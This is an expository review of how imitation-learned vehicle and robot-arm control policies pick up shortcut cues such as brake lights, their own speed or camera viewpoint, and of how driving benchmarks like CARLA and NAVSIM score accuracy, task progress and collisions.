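# Removing shortcut features from the control policies of vehicles and robots: effects on accuracy and safety

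## Learned control policies and the shortcuts they can learn

A control policy maps what a vehicle or robot senses to its next action. Many policies are now neural networks trained on recordings of an expert, such as a human driver or a person steering a robot arm by remote control. A network trained this way can learn to rely on a shortcut feature, which is a cue that predicts the expert's action in the recordings but is not a reason for it. A policy that relies on such a cue tends to fail when conditions change.

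*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration, a hypothetical case in which two networks of identical design learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Network A learns to brake when the light is on, a rule that is almost never wrong in the recordings. On the road, however, the light stays dark until the network itself brakes, so the car does not stop for a pedestrian ahead. Network B has to respond to the pedestrian because its image does not include the light, and it drives well. De Haan and colleagues also produced the effect in simulated control tasks and Atari games.

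*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) expresses the example in probabilities. In the recordings, P(brake | light on) is close to 1 and P(brake | light off) is close to 0. If a mechanic switches the light on by hand, the driver brakes no more often than before, so P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake), which is far below 1. The "do" marks a variable that somebody has set from outside rather than observed. An imitating policy that treats a correlate or an effect of the expert's action as its cause makes a mistake usually called causal confusion.

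### What goes in, what comes out, and how training works

Driving policies vary a good deal in their inputs. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists camera images, lidar, radar, maps, route commands, written instructions and the ego state, which is the vehicle's own speed, acceleration, heading and recent motion. Some policies output steering and throttle directly, while others output a planned path that a separate controller follows.

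In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) define a robot arm's policy as a function of the current camera images, a language instruction and the robot's proprioceptive state. This state is the robot's measurements of its own body, here its joint angles and gripper opening. The policy's action specifies the joint angles and gripper opening to move to next, in the same format as the state. A policy built on a pretrained vision-language model is called a vision-language-action model, and such models now control cars as well as robot arms.

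The simplest way to train any of these is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on the expert's recorded actions. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, look for the network weights θ that minimise

Σᵢ ℓ(π(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

where π is the policy and the sum runs over all recorded moments i. The observation oᵢ is a camera image together with the car's current speed, cᵢ is a command such as "take the next right", and aᵢ is what the expert did. The function ℓ measures the gap between the policy's action and the expert's; Codevilla and colleagues used the absolute difference. Robot-arm work often uses a probabilistic version, −Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ), which falls as the policy gives more probability to the action the expert took at time t. Neither formula contains anything about why the expert acted. A brake light and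 a pedestrian both lower the loss exactly as far as they help predict the pedal.

Reinforcement learning instead lets the policy act, scores the result with a reward, and adjusts the weights so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Guan and colleagues describe it as less dominant than imitation in end-to-end driving and most useful for tasks such as recovering from the policy's own errors.

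### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Open-loop evaluation scores a policy's outputs against recorded data, and the outputs don't affect what the policy observes next. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy acts in a simulator or the real world, so its actions affect what it observes later.

In an open-loop test, the recorded expert still presses the brake pedal, so the brake light comes on at the right moments and network A gets an excellent score. The light depends on network A's own output only in closed loop. There, the policy's own behaviour makes the observations differ from those in training, a difference known as covariate shift.

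Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found the same gap in real driving models, where two models with identical prediction error can differ dramatically in how well they drive. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared an older open-loop measure, the distance between planned and recorded paths, with the closed-loop driving scores of seven systems. The rank correlation was −0.36 (p = 0.43). Seven systems are too few to rule out a real relationship, but these results give no reliable basis for using that distance to pick the better driver.

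### A formal definition of a shortcut

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, split an observation into two parts. The task-relevant feature u is whatever ought to determine the action. For a robot picking up an object, that is the object's shape and position. The shortcut v is something else that happens to accompany it in the training data, such as a background texture. A sound policy satisfies

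P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

where a is the action and P(a | u, v) is the probability that the policy chooses a when it receives both u and v. In words: for a given u, changing v leaves the probability of every action where it was. A policy that breaks this equality is using the shortcut.

A policy can learn a shortcut when u and v are statistically dependent in the training data. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) created this dependence on purpose in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They fine-tuned π0, a vision-language-action model, on two sets of real-robot demonstrations. One set always paired camera viewpoint A with instruction C, and the other always paired viewpoint B with instruction D. When they then gave the robot instruction D from viewpoint A, it carried out instruction C. The viewpoint identified the task as reliably as the instruction did in the training data, so a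 policy could fit the demonstrations as well by using only the viewpoint as by using the instruction.

According to Tong and colleagues, which feature a model learns to use depends partly on how easy each one is to extract. The choice of model also matters. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the same two simulated tasks, each with its own viewpoint. A small model called SmolVLA showed no shortcut behaviour, but versions of it with a different vision-language backbone did.

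The equation is a requirement on the policy and may not hold in the recordings. A background texture may add no information about the expert's action once the object's position is known, in which case the equation holds in the recordings too. The brake light does add information, because two drivers who face the same pedestrian will brake at slightly different moments, for reasons not visible in any camera image, and the light shows when each driver brakes. In the recordings, P(a | u, v) therefore differs from P(a | u), and a network that uses the light will predict the expert's action better than any network that ignores it. Collecting more recordings of the same sort would not change this.

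### The cues that turn up in practice

The best-documented shortcuts in driving come from the car's own motion. Codevilla and colleagues described the inertia problem, which arises because a stationary car in ordinary recordings, such as one at a red light, nearly always stays stationary in the next moment. The policy therefore learns to link low speed with not accelerating, so it stops too often and has trouble starting again. In the related copycat problem, the subject of *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), a policy that receives past observations repeats the expert's previous action. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reported that ego state alone, with no camera, was enough for state-of-the-art open-loop planning results on the nuScenes driving dataset.

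Newer planners can also rely on shortcuts. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, replaced a planner's live camera input with stored features from earlier drives through the same place, so its only information about current traffic was its ego state. It still stopped at some crosswalks and red lights. In most of those cases the car was already braking when the test began and the planner continued to brake, so the initial ego state acted much like the dashboard light. A car's heading can also be a shortcut. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, rotated a simulated car that was waiting behind an obstacle for oncoming traffic. At about 10 to 15 degrees of rotation, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving, towards the oncoming cars. The expert in the training data had only ever turned out when the road was clear, so the planner could use the car's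 heading as a sign that it was safe to go.

A robot arm can learn a similar shortcut from its own body position. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an arm to put a pen into a holder on a table 80 cm high. It succeeded in 30 of 30 trials at that height and in none of 30 at either 72 or 90 cm. The policy had learned to associate the arm's absolute position with the training trajectories. When the researchers shifted the position readings to match the new table height, the arm again succeeded in 30 of 30 trials. This is good evidence that the position input caused the failures, rather than the change in the camera's view of the table.

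Background and camera view are another group of shortcuts, as in the viewpoint experiment of Xing and colleagues. They attribute these shortcuts to how large robot datasets are assembled: many laboratories each record a few tasks in one room from a few angles, so the room's appearance is enough to identify the task.

Finally, a policy can learn to respond to objects that merely co-occur with an action. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that slows down near a particular building facade because drivers in the logs often slowed there. At roadworks, the *PlanT 2.0* planner reacted to the traffic cones but ignored the warning sign in front of them, so with the cones removed it planned to drive into the sign. This shortcut is subtler because cones are also something a planner should avoid. *CADET* judges which objects should count by whether they can physically affect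 the driving decision, for example because they are in the car's path or about to enter it. Statistics alone cannot show whether the facade matters if drivers slow near it in every recording.

Researchers have found fixes for many of these cases individually, but Guo, Dong and colleagues know of no fix shown to transfer from one case to another. They call the whole family of failures a standing hazard of imitation learning. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) likewise treats shortcut learning as an open challenge in end-to-end driving. Guo, Dong and colleagues also note a dissenting view that attributes the failures to covariate shift rather than causal confusion.

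### Irrelevant cues and mixed cues

A building facade is never a reason to brake. Speed is harder to classify as a shortcut. It is a poor guide to whether something ahead calls for braking, since a falling speed shows only that somebody has already decided to slow the car. But a policy that has to stop for a lorry needs the speed to determine how hard to brake. The constant deceleration that just stops a car travelling at speed s within distance d is s²/(2d). If the lorry is 25 metres ahead, a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 2 m/s², which is gentle, while a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 8 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop.

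Irrelevant cues never affect which action is right, while mixed cues are a shortcut for one part of the action and a cause of another. The definition above extends to mixed cues if we split braking into the decision to brake, b, and the force, m. If u is the situation on the road and s is the mixed cue, a sound policy satisfies P(b | u, s) = P(b | u), while P(m | b, u, s) rightly depends on s.

That split is a simplification, because speed also affects when a car should brake. A fast car has to start braking earlier than a slow one. Codevilla and colleagues even say that without speed a model cannot learn if and when it should brake or accelerate. Speed is still a shortcut when the model uses it in place of the lorry.

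In one current driving model, the car's motion history is both a useful input and a shortcut. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed the inputs of Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action model for driving, one at a time. Removing the motion history changed the forward part of the planned path roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Some of this reliance is appropriate, because how far a car travels in the next six seconds depends on its speed. The shortcut shows up when the car needs to brake for something ahead. In 24 simulated scenes where a vehicle ahead stopped and only braking would avoid a collision, the model slowed a little and still hit the vehicle in 13.

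Removing the speed input entirely also creates a risk. The *PlanT 2.0* planner does not receive its current speed and appears to infer it from the speed limit. As the limit increased, the planner planned to stop closer to a crossing pedestrian. Gerstenecker and colleagues warn that a car already moving slowly might stop decelerating, or even speed up, to match a braking pattern from training. They had tried adding speed in preliminary experiments, but causal confusion reduced performance more than the extra information improved it.

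Whether a cue is mixed can also depend on what the policy outputs. Zhao and colleagues point out that if a robot-arm policy outputs changes in joint angle, the right action depends on body position, because the same change moves the hand differently from different starting angles. If the policy instead outputs the displacement of the hand, the same view of the table requires the same displacement at any height, so the absolute position can be removed from the policy's input.

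Removing an irrelevant cue may lower accuracy on recorded data, but the policy loses nothing it needs for the task. A mixed cue also carries information the policy needs, so if the cue is removed, the policy has to reconstruct that information from other inputs. Gerigk and colleagues raise the related concern that, for general-purpose robots, an input that is useless for one task may be essential for the next.

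### What removal can change

The question is how removing a shortcut feature affects accuracy, task performance and the unsafe-event rate. Accuracy is how closely the policy's actions match the expert's on recorded data. Task performance is how much of the job the policy completes, such as the share of a route driven or of objects placed. The unsafe-event rate is the number of collisions, near misses or safety interventions per run, per scenario or per kilometre.

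A policy that predicts expert actions better does not always drive better. de Haan and colleagues report results from Dequan Wang's group, who trained driving policies in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* with and without the car's past positions as input. The policy without this history predicted held-out expert actions less well, with a perplexity (lower is better) of 0.989 against 0.834 for the policy with it. But it needed fewer interventions, 1.30 on average against 2.94, and had fewer collisions, 3.38 against 6.49. The collision figures vary so widely between runs that the size of the difference in collisions is uncertain.

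Safety and task performance can also diverge, since a car can avoid most collisions by barely moving. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates four seconds of driving from each plan, the camera-less planner of Löwens and colleagues scored 98.3 for avoiding at-fault collisions, compared with 99.0 for the original with cameras. It achieved this partly by driving more cautiously where traffic was likely, and its progress score fell from 90.0 to 86.0.

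## How feedback turns a predictive cue into unsafe behaviour

A cue that reflects earlier actions, like the past positions in the *Grand Theft Auto V* experiment, can be reliable while the expert chooses those actions but useless once the policy chooses them. A policy that uses such a cue can therefore predict the expert better than one that doesn't, and still have more collisions.

### A stop in 100 frames

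Suppose an expert drives towards a pedestrian for 90 frames of video, then brakes for the last 10. The only actions are "drive" and "brake". One policy repeats the previous action. Another chooses its action based on the current camera image and gets 5% of frames wrong, with independent errors.

On the recording, the copying policy makes 99 predictions, because the first frame has no previous action to copy. It gets 98 right, missing only frame 91, where the expert switches to braking. From frame 92 it predicts braking correctly, because the expert was already braking in the previous frame. The vision-based policy gets about 94 of the same 99 frames right.

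Each policy now controls the car, starting with "drive" in frame 1. At frame 91 the copying policy's previous action is "drive", so it drives again. That makes "drive" the previous action at frame 92, and the car continues towards the pedestrian. In the recording, the expert braked at frame 91, so the previous action at frame 92 was "brake", but no expert makes that correction when the policy controls the car. The vision-based policy has a 95% chance of braking at frame 91 and a 99.75% chance of having braked by frame 92. It also brakes needlessly in four or five of the first 90 frames.

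| | Copies the previous action | Uses the image, 5% random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the recording | 1 of 99 frames (1%) | about 5 of 99 (5%) |
| Wrong when driving | 10 of 99 frames (10%) | about 5 of 99 (5%) |
| Frames braked, of the 10 needed | 0 | 9.5 on average |

The example is simplified. Real policies choose how hard to brake, and needless braking would slow the car and change what its camera sees later. Real networks also combine cues, so few rely on copying alone. The most generous assumption is that vision errors are independent. Consecutive frames look nearly identical, so a network that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. If all five errors fell on frames 91 to 95, the vision-based car would still be 95% accurate, but at ten frames a second it would brake half a second late. At 10 metres per second, it would travel five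 metres further before braking, and could hit someone even though its policy avoids the shortcut.

### When training settles on copying

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, worked out when behaviour cloning favours the copying policy. Let ε_CP be the fraction of frames where the expert's action changes in a way that past actions do not predict, and count each as an error of 1 for the copying policy. Let E be the training error of the policy that would drive best. E is usually above zero, because demonstrations are noisy and networks are imperfect. Copying has the lower training loss whenever

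E > ε_CP

In the example, E is 0.05 and ε_CP is 1/99, or about 0.01, so copying has the lower error. Recording the same stop at twice the frame rate would roughly halve ε_CP without changing the vision error.

Wen and colleagues concede that the argument is not fully rigorous, since a third policy might have lower error than the copier and also drive well. For example, a network could repeat its last action unless the image shows a reason to stop. But checking the image improves its predictions in only one frame out of 99, so learning to do so reduces training error very little. Withholding the previous action does not reliably prevent copying, because networks commonly infer that action from a series of past images.

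They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, in dense traffic. Networks that received a history of images completed 33.0% of the test drives, compared with 42.7% for networks that received only the current image. That gap is weak evidence by itself, because there were only three training runs of each kind, with a spread of up to nine points. The errors on held-out recordings are more direct evidence of copying, because the networks with a history predicted the expert's actions better in ordinary frames but worse in frames where the action changed. Their driving was also more repetitive than the expert's. A small network that received only past actions predicted their actions with a squared error of 0.0097, compared with 0.016 for the expert's.

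*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) points out that copying the previous action is not overfitting, since training and validation loss are both low. De Haan and colleagues showed this in Pong by printing the previous action as a small number on the screen. Policies trained with the number had lower validation loss but scored worse in play than policies trained without it.

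Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, ran the driving experiment a second time with the overhead view fixed to point north. Adding past positions again improved the predictions, lowering perplexity from 0.969 to 0.853, but collisions rose about 2.7-fold, though with wide variation between runs.

A test for copying therefore has to break the link between past and future motion. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) built one from real Waymo recordings in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*. The test gives a planner the same one second of driving history with several different destinations, such as a left turn or a lane change, so continuing the past motion cannot suit them all.

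### The car that stays stopped

With the two actions swapped, the expert waits at a red light for 90 frames and then drives for 10. Copying the previous action still predicts 98 of 99 frames correctly. But a policy that starts from a standstill and copies its own previous action never moves, so it has no collisions but doesn't complete the route.

Codevilla and colleagues measured this failure, which they called the inertia problem, in 2019. They trained networks on 2, 10, 50 or 100 hours of driving by a rule-based expert in one simulated town. The networks had no record of past actions, but a speed input of zero gave them much the same information.

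Codevilla and colleagues' NoCrash test has 25 routes at each of three traffic levels, in the training town and a new one, and in familiar and new weather. A drive fails if the car hits something with more than a set force or runs out of time. The researchers attributed a failure to inertia if the car had stood still, without applying the throttle, for at least 8 seconds before time ran out.

The share of inertia failures rose with the amount of training data. On the new town's empty streets in new weather, the networks trained on 10 hours completed 90.7% of drives and timed out in 4%, while those trained on 100 hours completed 55.3% and timed out in 42%. Some of these timeouts may have had causes other than inertia. With regular traffic, success fell from 56.7% to 42.7%, and the share of drives ending in a collision fell from about 37% to 29%, partly because more of the cars were standing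 still.

Codevilla and colleagues explain that extra hours of ordinary driving mostly add more of the most common behaviour, such as waiting at lights. The effect was not uniform. In the new town under familiar weather, training on 100 hours did slightly better than training on 10 (72.3% against 66.0% in empty streets), and results varied a lot with the random seed. The networks were also trained to predict the car's speed from the image, a task meant to counter inertia. Alpamayo-1.5 relies heavily on motion history, which suggests that current driving models could still be vulnerable.

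Making the car accelerate more readily is a poor fix. As Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) explain in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, more throttle leaves fewer cars stuck at a standstill but leads to higher speeds and more collisions.

### How fast errors accumulate

A real copying policy would sometimes slip, and each slip would become its next input. Suppose the right action is "drive" throughout, and at every step the policy repeats its previous action with probability 1 − ε and switches with probability ε. After one switch it stays wrong until the next. The chance that it is wrong at step t is

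(1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵗ) / 2

With ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, this adds up to about 29 mistakes. On a recording, where the policy receives the correct previous action at every step, it would make one. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example with the same total, from a 2006 paper by Kääriäinen, to show that errors can grow with the square of the run's length.

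Their general bound covers any cloned policy π. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. Let ε be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert π\*, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

The chance of at least one mistake along the expert's path is at most Tε. After a mistake the policy may be somewhere the expert never went, so the bound includes the full cost of 1 for each remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying these limits gives T²ε. For the copying policy in the 100-frame example, this is about 100, which is the highest cost possible, so the bound guarantees nothing.

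Growth is linear if the policy makes few mistakes on the states that it visits itself:

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε′

Here ε′ is the rate of disagreement on the policy's own states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. The bound helps only if u is small. An expert can quickly steer back from a drift of a few centimetres, so that mistake adds little. A mistake that no later action can undo, such as hitting a pedestrian, may add a cost at every remaining step. In that case u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows quadratically with T.

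Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, is designed to achieve a low ε′. It runs the policy, records what the expert would do in the states reached, adds these actions to the training data and retrains. Given enough data and a suitable loss function, about uT rounds (ignoring logarithmic factors) produce at least one policy that meets the linear bound plus a constant. In that guarantee, ε′ becomes the lowest average error that any single policy of the chosen type could reach on all the states collected, and DAgger cannot remove that error if it is high.

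A policy that relies on a shortcut can meet the first bound's assumption of small error without meeting the second's. The copying policy has an ε of 1% and an ε′ of 10%. The vision-based policy has 5% for both, because its errors do not depend on its previous actions. Choosing the policy with the lower ε therefore means choosing the copying policy, which has the higher ε′.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning, too, can achieve linear rather than quadratic growth if it minimises the logarithmic loss, the −Σ log π used in robot-arm work. The proof requires a deterministic expert that the network can represent exactly, and one set of weights for all time steps. For experts who act partly at random, quadratic growth remains unavoidable in the worst case. Much driving data does not meet these conditions. For example, Codevilla's rule-based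 expert used the exact positions of all vehicles and pedestrians, which a network could hardly infer from one image.

With continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, errors can grow faster in the worst case. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which the error doubles at every step. If the arm's position is off by e, the policy's response to that position can add another error of e, leaving the next position off by 2e. Ten doublings turn a hundredth of a millimetre into about a centimetre. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), changing the learning procedure alone cannot rule out such exponential growth.

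Acting on an older observation slows the growth of error, because less error had built up when the camera recorded it. On 90 simulated arm tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found that policies succeeded 94.0% of the time when they acted on a delayed observation and 68.9% when they used the current one. Part of the gain came from better imitation of human pauses. Lazzati and colleagues also argue that policies with a long history do poorly because each added frame multiplies the possible inputs, so a fixed set of demonstrations covers a smaller share of them. Copying may therefore explain only some of the poor results.

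### Shortcuts and ordinary covariate shift

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that causal confusion is only a form of covariate shift. They point out that the network in de Haan and colleagues' experiments can observe every variable that influences the expert. The expert's actions would therefore have the same distribution whether the state s was set by hand or only observed, P(a | do(s)) = P(a | s), and cloning would reproduce the expert's behaviour given unlimited data covering every combination of inputs. They attribute the failures to limited data or a network that cannot represent the expert, and argue that feedback makes these failures worse.

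As an exception, Spencer and colleagues allow that cloning can fail even with unlimited data if a hidden cause influences both past and present actions. Human driving probably has many such causes, including the unseen reasons why two drivers brake at different moments for the same pedestrian.

Whichever account is right, the two problems need different data. If a car steers slightly wrong and drifts towards the kerb, its network may use all the right cues and still fail, because the expert never drove that close to the kerb. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, closed-loop success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy meets. For drift, recordings of recoveries provide that coverage. Codevilla and colleagues included some, by pushing the expert's steering off course at random and recording the corrections, but their cars still got stuck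 at standstill. The recordings often show a car stopped in the middle of its lane, but when the policy itself caused the stop, the low speed no longer indicates that the car should wait.

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes by whether the network can reproduce the expert and whether the expert visited the states the policy reaches.

| Regime | Can the network reproduce the expert? | Did the expert visit the policy's states? | What gives linear growth or better |
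|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Plain cloning with enough data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if only rarely | The same recordings, reweighted using a simulator |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | An expert who labels the policy's own states |

In the Goldilocks regime, the policy visits no state more than C times as often as the expert did, and plain cloning adds a cost of at most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller. The 100-frame stop is in this regime if the image shows only whether the road is clear or blocked. A blocked road with "drive" as the previous action occurs once in the expert's 99 frames and ten times in the copying policy's run, so C is 10. Weighting each frame by how often the copying policy encounters it raises that policy's training error from 1% to 10%. The vision-based policy's error stays at 5%, so it now has the lower loss.

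If the image also shows how close the pedestrian is, stopping becomes a case of the hard regime. The expert was never near the pedestrian with "drive" as the previous action, so the recording has no such frame to reweight. A recording of someone who braked late would include one.

In the easy regime, where the network can match the expert exactly, more data of the same kind removes a shortcut. Copying the previous action produces errors at frames where the expert's action changes, so enough of these frames rule copying out. Spencer and colleagues used plain cloning to train policies on 25 expert runs in each of seven standard control tasks, and came close to the expert in most of them. They also report reasonable results on de Haan and colleagues' tasks after improving the optimisation and changing the network. In the original experiments, policies that received the previous action as input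 had needed many more demonstrations or had failed.

Outside the easy regime, ten times as many similar recordings contain ten times as many changes of action but also ten times as many frames in between, so ε_CP stays the same. The advantage of copying also stays the same once E has stopped falling. It is more useful to add recordings in which the cue and the right action differ. Another option is to change the training itself. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* uses adversarial training to remove the previous action from the network's internal features.

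Guo and colleagues describe a robot-arm problem that no amount of data can fix. They add a small correction module to a trained policy and train it to predict the difference between a human operator's action and the policy's own, a_h − a_b. If the module also receives a_b as input, it can produce the −a_b term by negating that input. It then has to learn the operator's entire action from the images, in the situations where the much larger policy failed. Guo and colleagues prove that, for any training set, training the module this way is the same problem as cloning the operator from scratch.

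## Measuring unsafe events against task performance

Researchers must choose what to measure before they can tell whether removing a shortcut makes a policy safer. In the 100-frame example, the policy that copied its previous action had the fewest errors on the recording but never braked for the pedestrian. Each common measure detects some failures and misses others.

### Displacement error and the open-loop collision rate

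Displacement error is the average distance between where a policy plans to be and where the expert went:

(1/T) Σₜ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖

Here p̂ₜ is the planned position at future moment t, pₜ is the recorded position, and T is the number of moments. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) point out in *NAVSIM* that a safe path scores poorly if the human driver took a different one. The open-loop collision rate is the share of planned paths that overlap the recorded positions of other road users. Those road users follow the recording, so they don't brake or swerve to avoid the car.

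In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li and colleagues tested how much these measures depend on a planner's inputs. Using the nuScenes recordings, they changed the inputs of VAD, a planner that receives camera images and ego state, one at a time. They also added their own measure, the share of planned paths that cross a kerb.

| Input to VAD | Displacement error | Collisions with surrounding objects | Kerb collisions |
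|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, its scores for detecting objects and mapping the road fell to zero, but its planned path moved only 9 cm further from the expert's on average. The collision rate rose by about two-thirds, but it was so low to begin with that the increase was only 0.2 percentage points. Their own network, which used only ego state, had an error of 0.35 m and a collision rate of 0.37%. They attribute these results partly to the data, since the car drives straight in 73.9% of nuScenes.

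When its speed input was set to zero, VAD planned to stay almost still. This halved its kerb collisions but multiplied its collisions with other objects by 24, probably because recorded cars drove through the space where it had stopped. Another planner, UniAD, showed the reverse trade-off. An optional step that adjusts its path to avoid other road users cut collisions with other objects from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised kerb collisions from 1.72% to 7.83%.

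More varied recordings make displacement error more informative. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*, trained a network that received only ego state on simulated drives with many more turns and obstacles. Its error was 3.64 m, compared with less than 1 m for UniAD and VAD, so displacement error did reveal that a policy with no view of its surroundings performed worse.

### CARLA's driving score and success rate

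The CARLA simulator has a public leaderboard that ranks policies by driving score, a closed-loop measure. For route i it is

DSᵢ = Rᵢ × Pᵢ

where Rᵢ is the percentage of the route completed and Pᵢ is a penalty term that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. The final score is the mean over all routes. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the penalty term is a product, Pᵢ = Πⱼ pⱼ^nⱼ, where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and pⱼ is the factor for that type. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, in use since March 2025, replaced it with

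Pᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ cⱼnⱼ)

| Infraction | Factor p (2.0) | Coefficient c (2.1) | Full route with one such infraction (2.0 / 2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50 / 50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 60 / 58.8 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 65 / 62.5 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 70 / 71.4 |

Suppose one policy completes every route but hits one vehicle on each, while a second drives the first 60% of every route perfectly and then stops for good. Under version 2.0 both score 60. Under version 2.1 the first scores 58.8 and the second 60. The driving score therefore barely distinguishes a policy that collides on every route from one that never collides. If the first policy hit a pedestrian on each route instead of a vehicle, it would score the same as a policy that drove perfectly and stopped halfway.

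Under version 2.0, a car could also score higher by stopping early. A car that hits one vehicle in each quarter of a route scores 100 × 0.6⁴ = 13.0 if it finishes and 50 × 0.6² = 18.0 if it stops halfway. CARLA's organisers reported that entrants had noticed this and were looking for the best moment to stop, so the organisers changed the formula. Under version 2.1, the same car scores 26.3 for finishing and 20.8 for stopping halfway. Gerstenecker and colleagues also point out that under the product formula, a policy's score can fall when it completes more of a route, even if its infraction rate stays constant.

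A drop in driving score is also hard to trace to its cause. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that collisions often leave the car blocked or out of time, so a single crash can reduce both P and R.

Bench2Drive keeps the product formula but divides the test into 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one difficult situation such as a cut-in or a pedestrian crossing. It also measures the success rate, the share of routes that a policy finishes in time with no infraction. The two measures can rank policies differently. In Jia and colleagues' results, UniAD and a simpler planner called TCP-traj had driving scores of 37.7 and 36.8, but UniAD succeeded on only 9.5% of routes, compared with 26.8% for TCP-traj. TCP-traj's displacement error was more than twice UniAD's.

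Success rate is also limited because it gives every failure the same weight. A policy that hits a vehicle on every route and one that stops 60% of the way through each one both have a success rate of zero.

*Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) measured the same problem in current driving policies by separately scoring whether they stop or continue when they should. BridgeDrive had the fourth-highest driving score, 71.8, and the lowest decision accuracy of any policy, 0.26. TF++ had the lowest driving score, 59.5, and a decision accuracy of 0.49. In one of the tests, TF++ stopped every time the way ahead was too narrow.

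### PDMS and EPDMS

The NAVSIM benchmark gives a policy one moment from a real recording and asks for a four-second plan. A simple simulator then carries out the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The policy receives no new observations during those four seconds, so the test is still open-loop. Dauner and colleagues define its score as

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

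- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a road user, ½ if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance gained along the route, as a fraction of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car would at any point hit something within a set time by holding its speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
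- C (comfort) depends on whether acceleration and jerk stay within limits.

The benchmark averages the score over all scenes and usually reports it out of 100. Because NC multiplies all the other terms, one collision with a road user reduces a scene's score to zero, a much harsher penalty than CARLA's. Across many scenes, though, progress can still make up for collisions, so a policy can collide more often than another and have the same PDMS. If all other terms are perfect, one extra collision per 100 scenes lowers the average by one point, as does a loss of 2.4 percentage points of progress.

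NC also excludes collisions that happen while the car is stationary and certain collisions from behind. If a car brakes hard for no reason and the car following hits it, the collision may not lower its NC score. This matters when a policy has lost a cue it used to time its braking, because needless braking is one likely result.

NAVSIM reduces the influence of easy scenes by excluding those where a policy of holding speed and heading scored above 80. On the full dataset, that policy scored 79 and human drivers scored 91. On the filtered test set, it scored about 21, a network given only ego state scored 65.6, planners with cameras scored around 84, and human drivers scored 94.8. Blind driving is therefore much easier to detect on NAVSIM than on nuScenes. Even so, the ego-state network avoided at-fault collisions in roughly 93% of scenes.

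Version 2 of the benchmark uses an extended score, EPDMS, which adds two multiplying terms, for driving direction and traffic lights (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025, *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*). The average now combines progress and time to collision, weighted 5 each, with lane keeping and two comfort terms, weighted 2 each. The score does not penalize a policy for breaking a rule that the human driver broke in the same scene.

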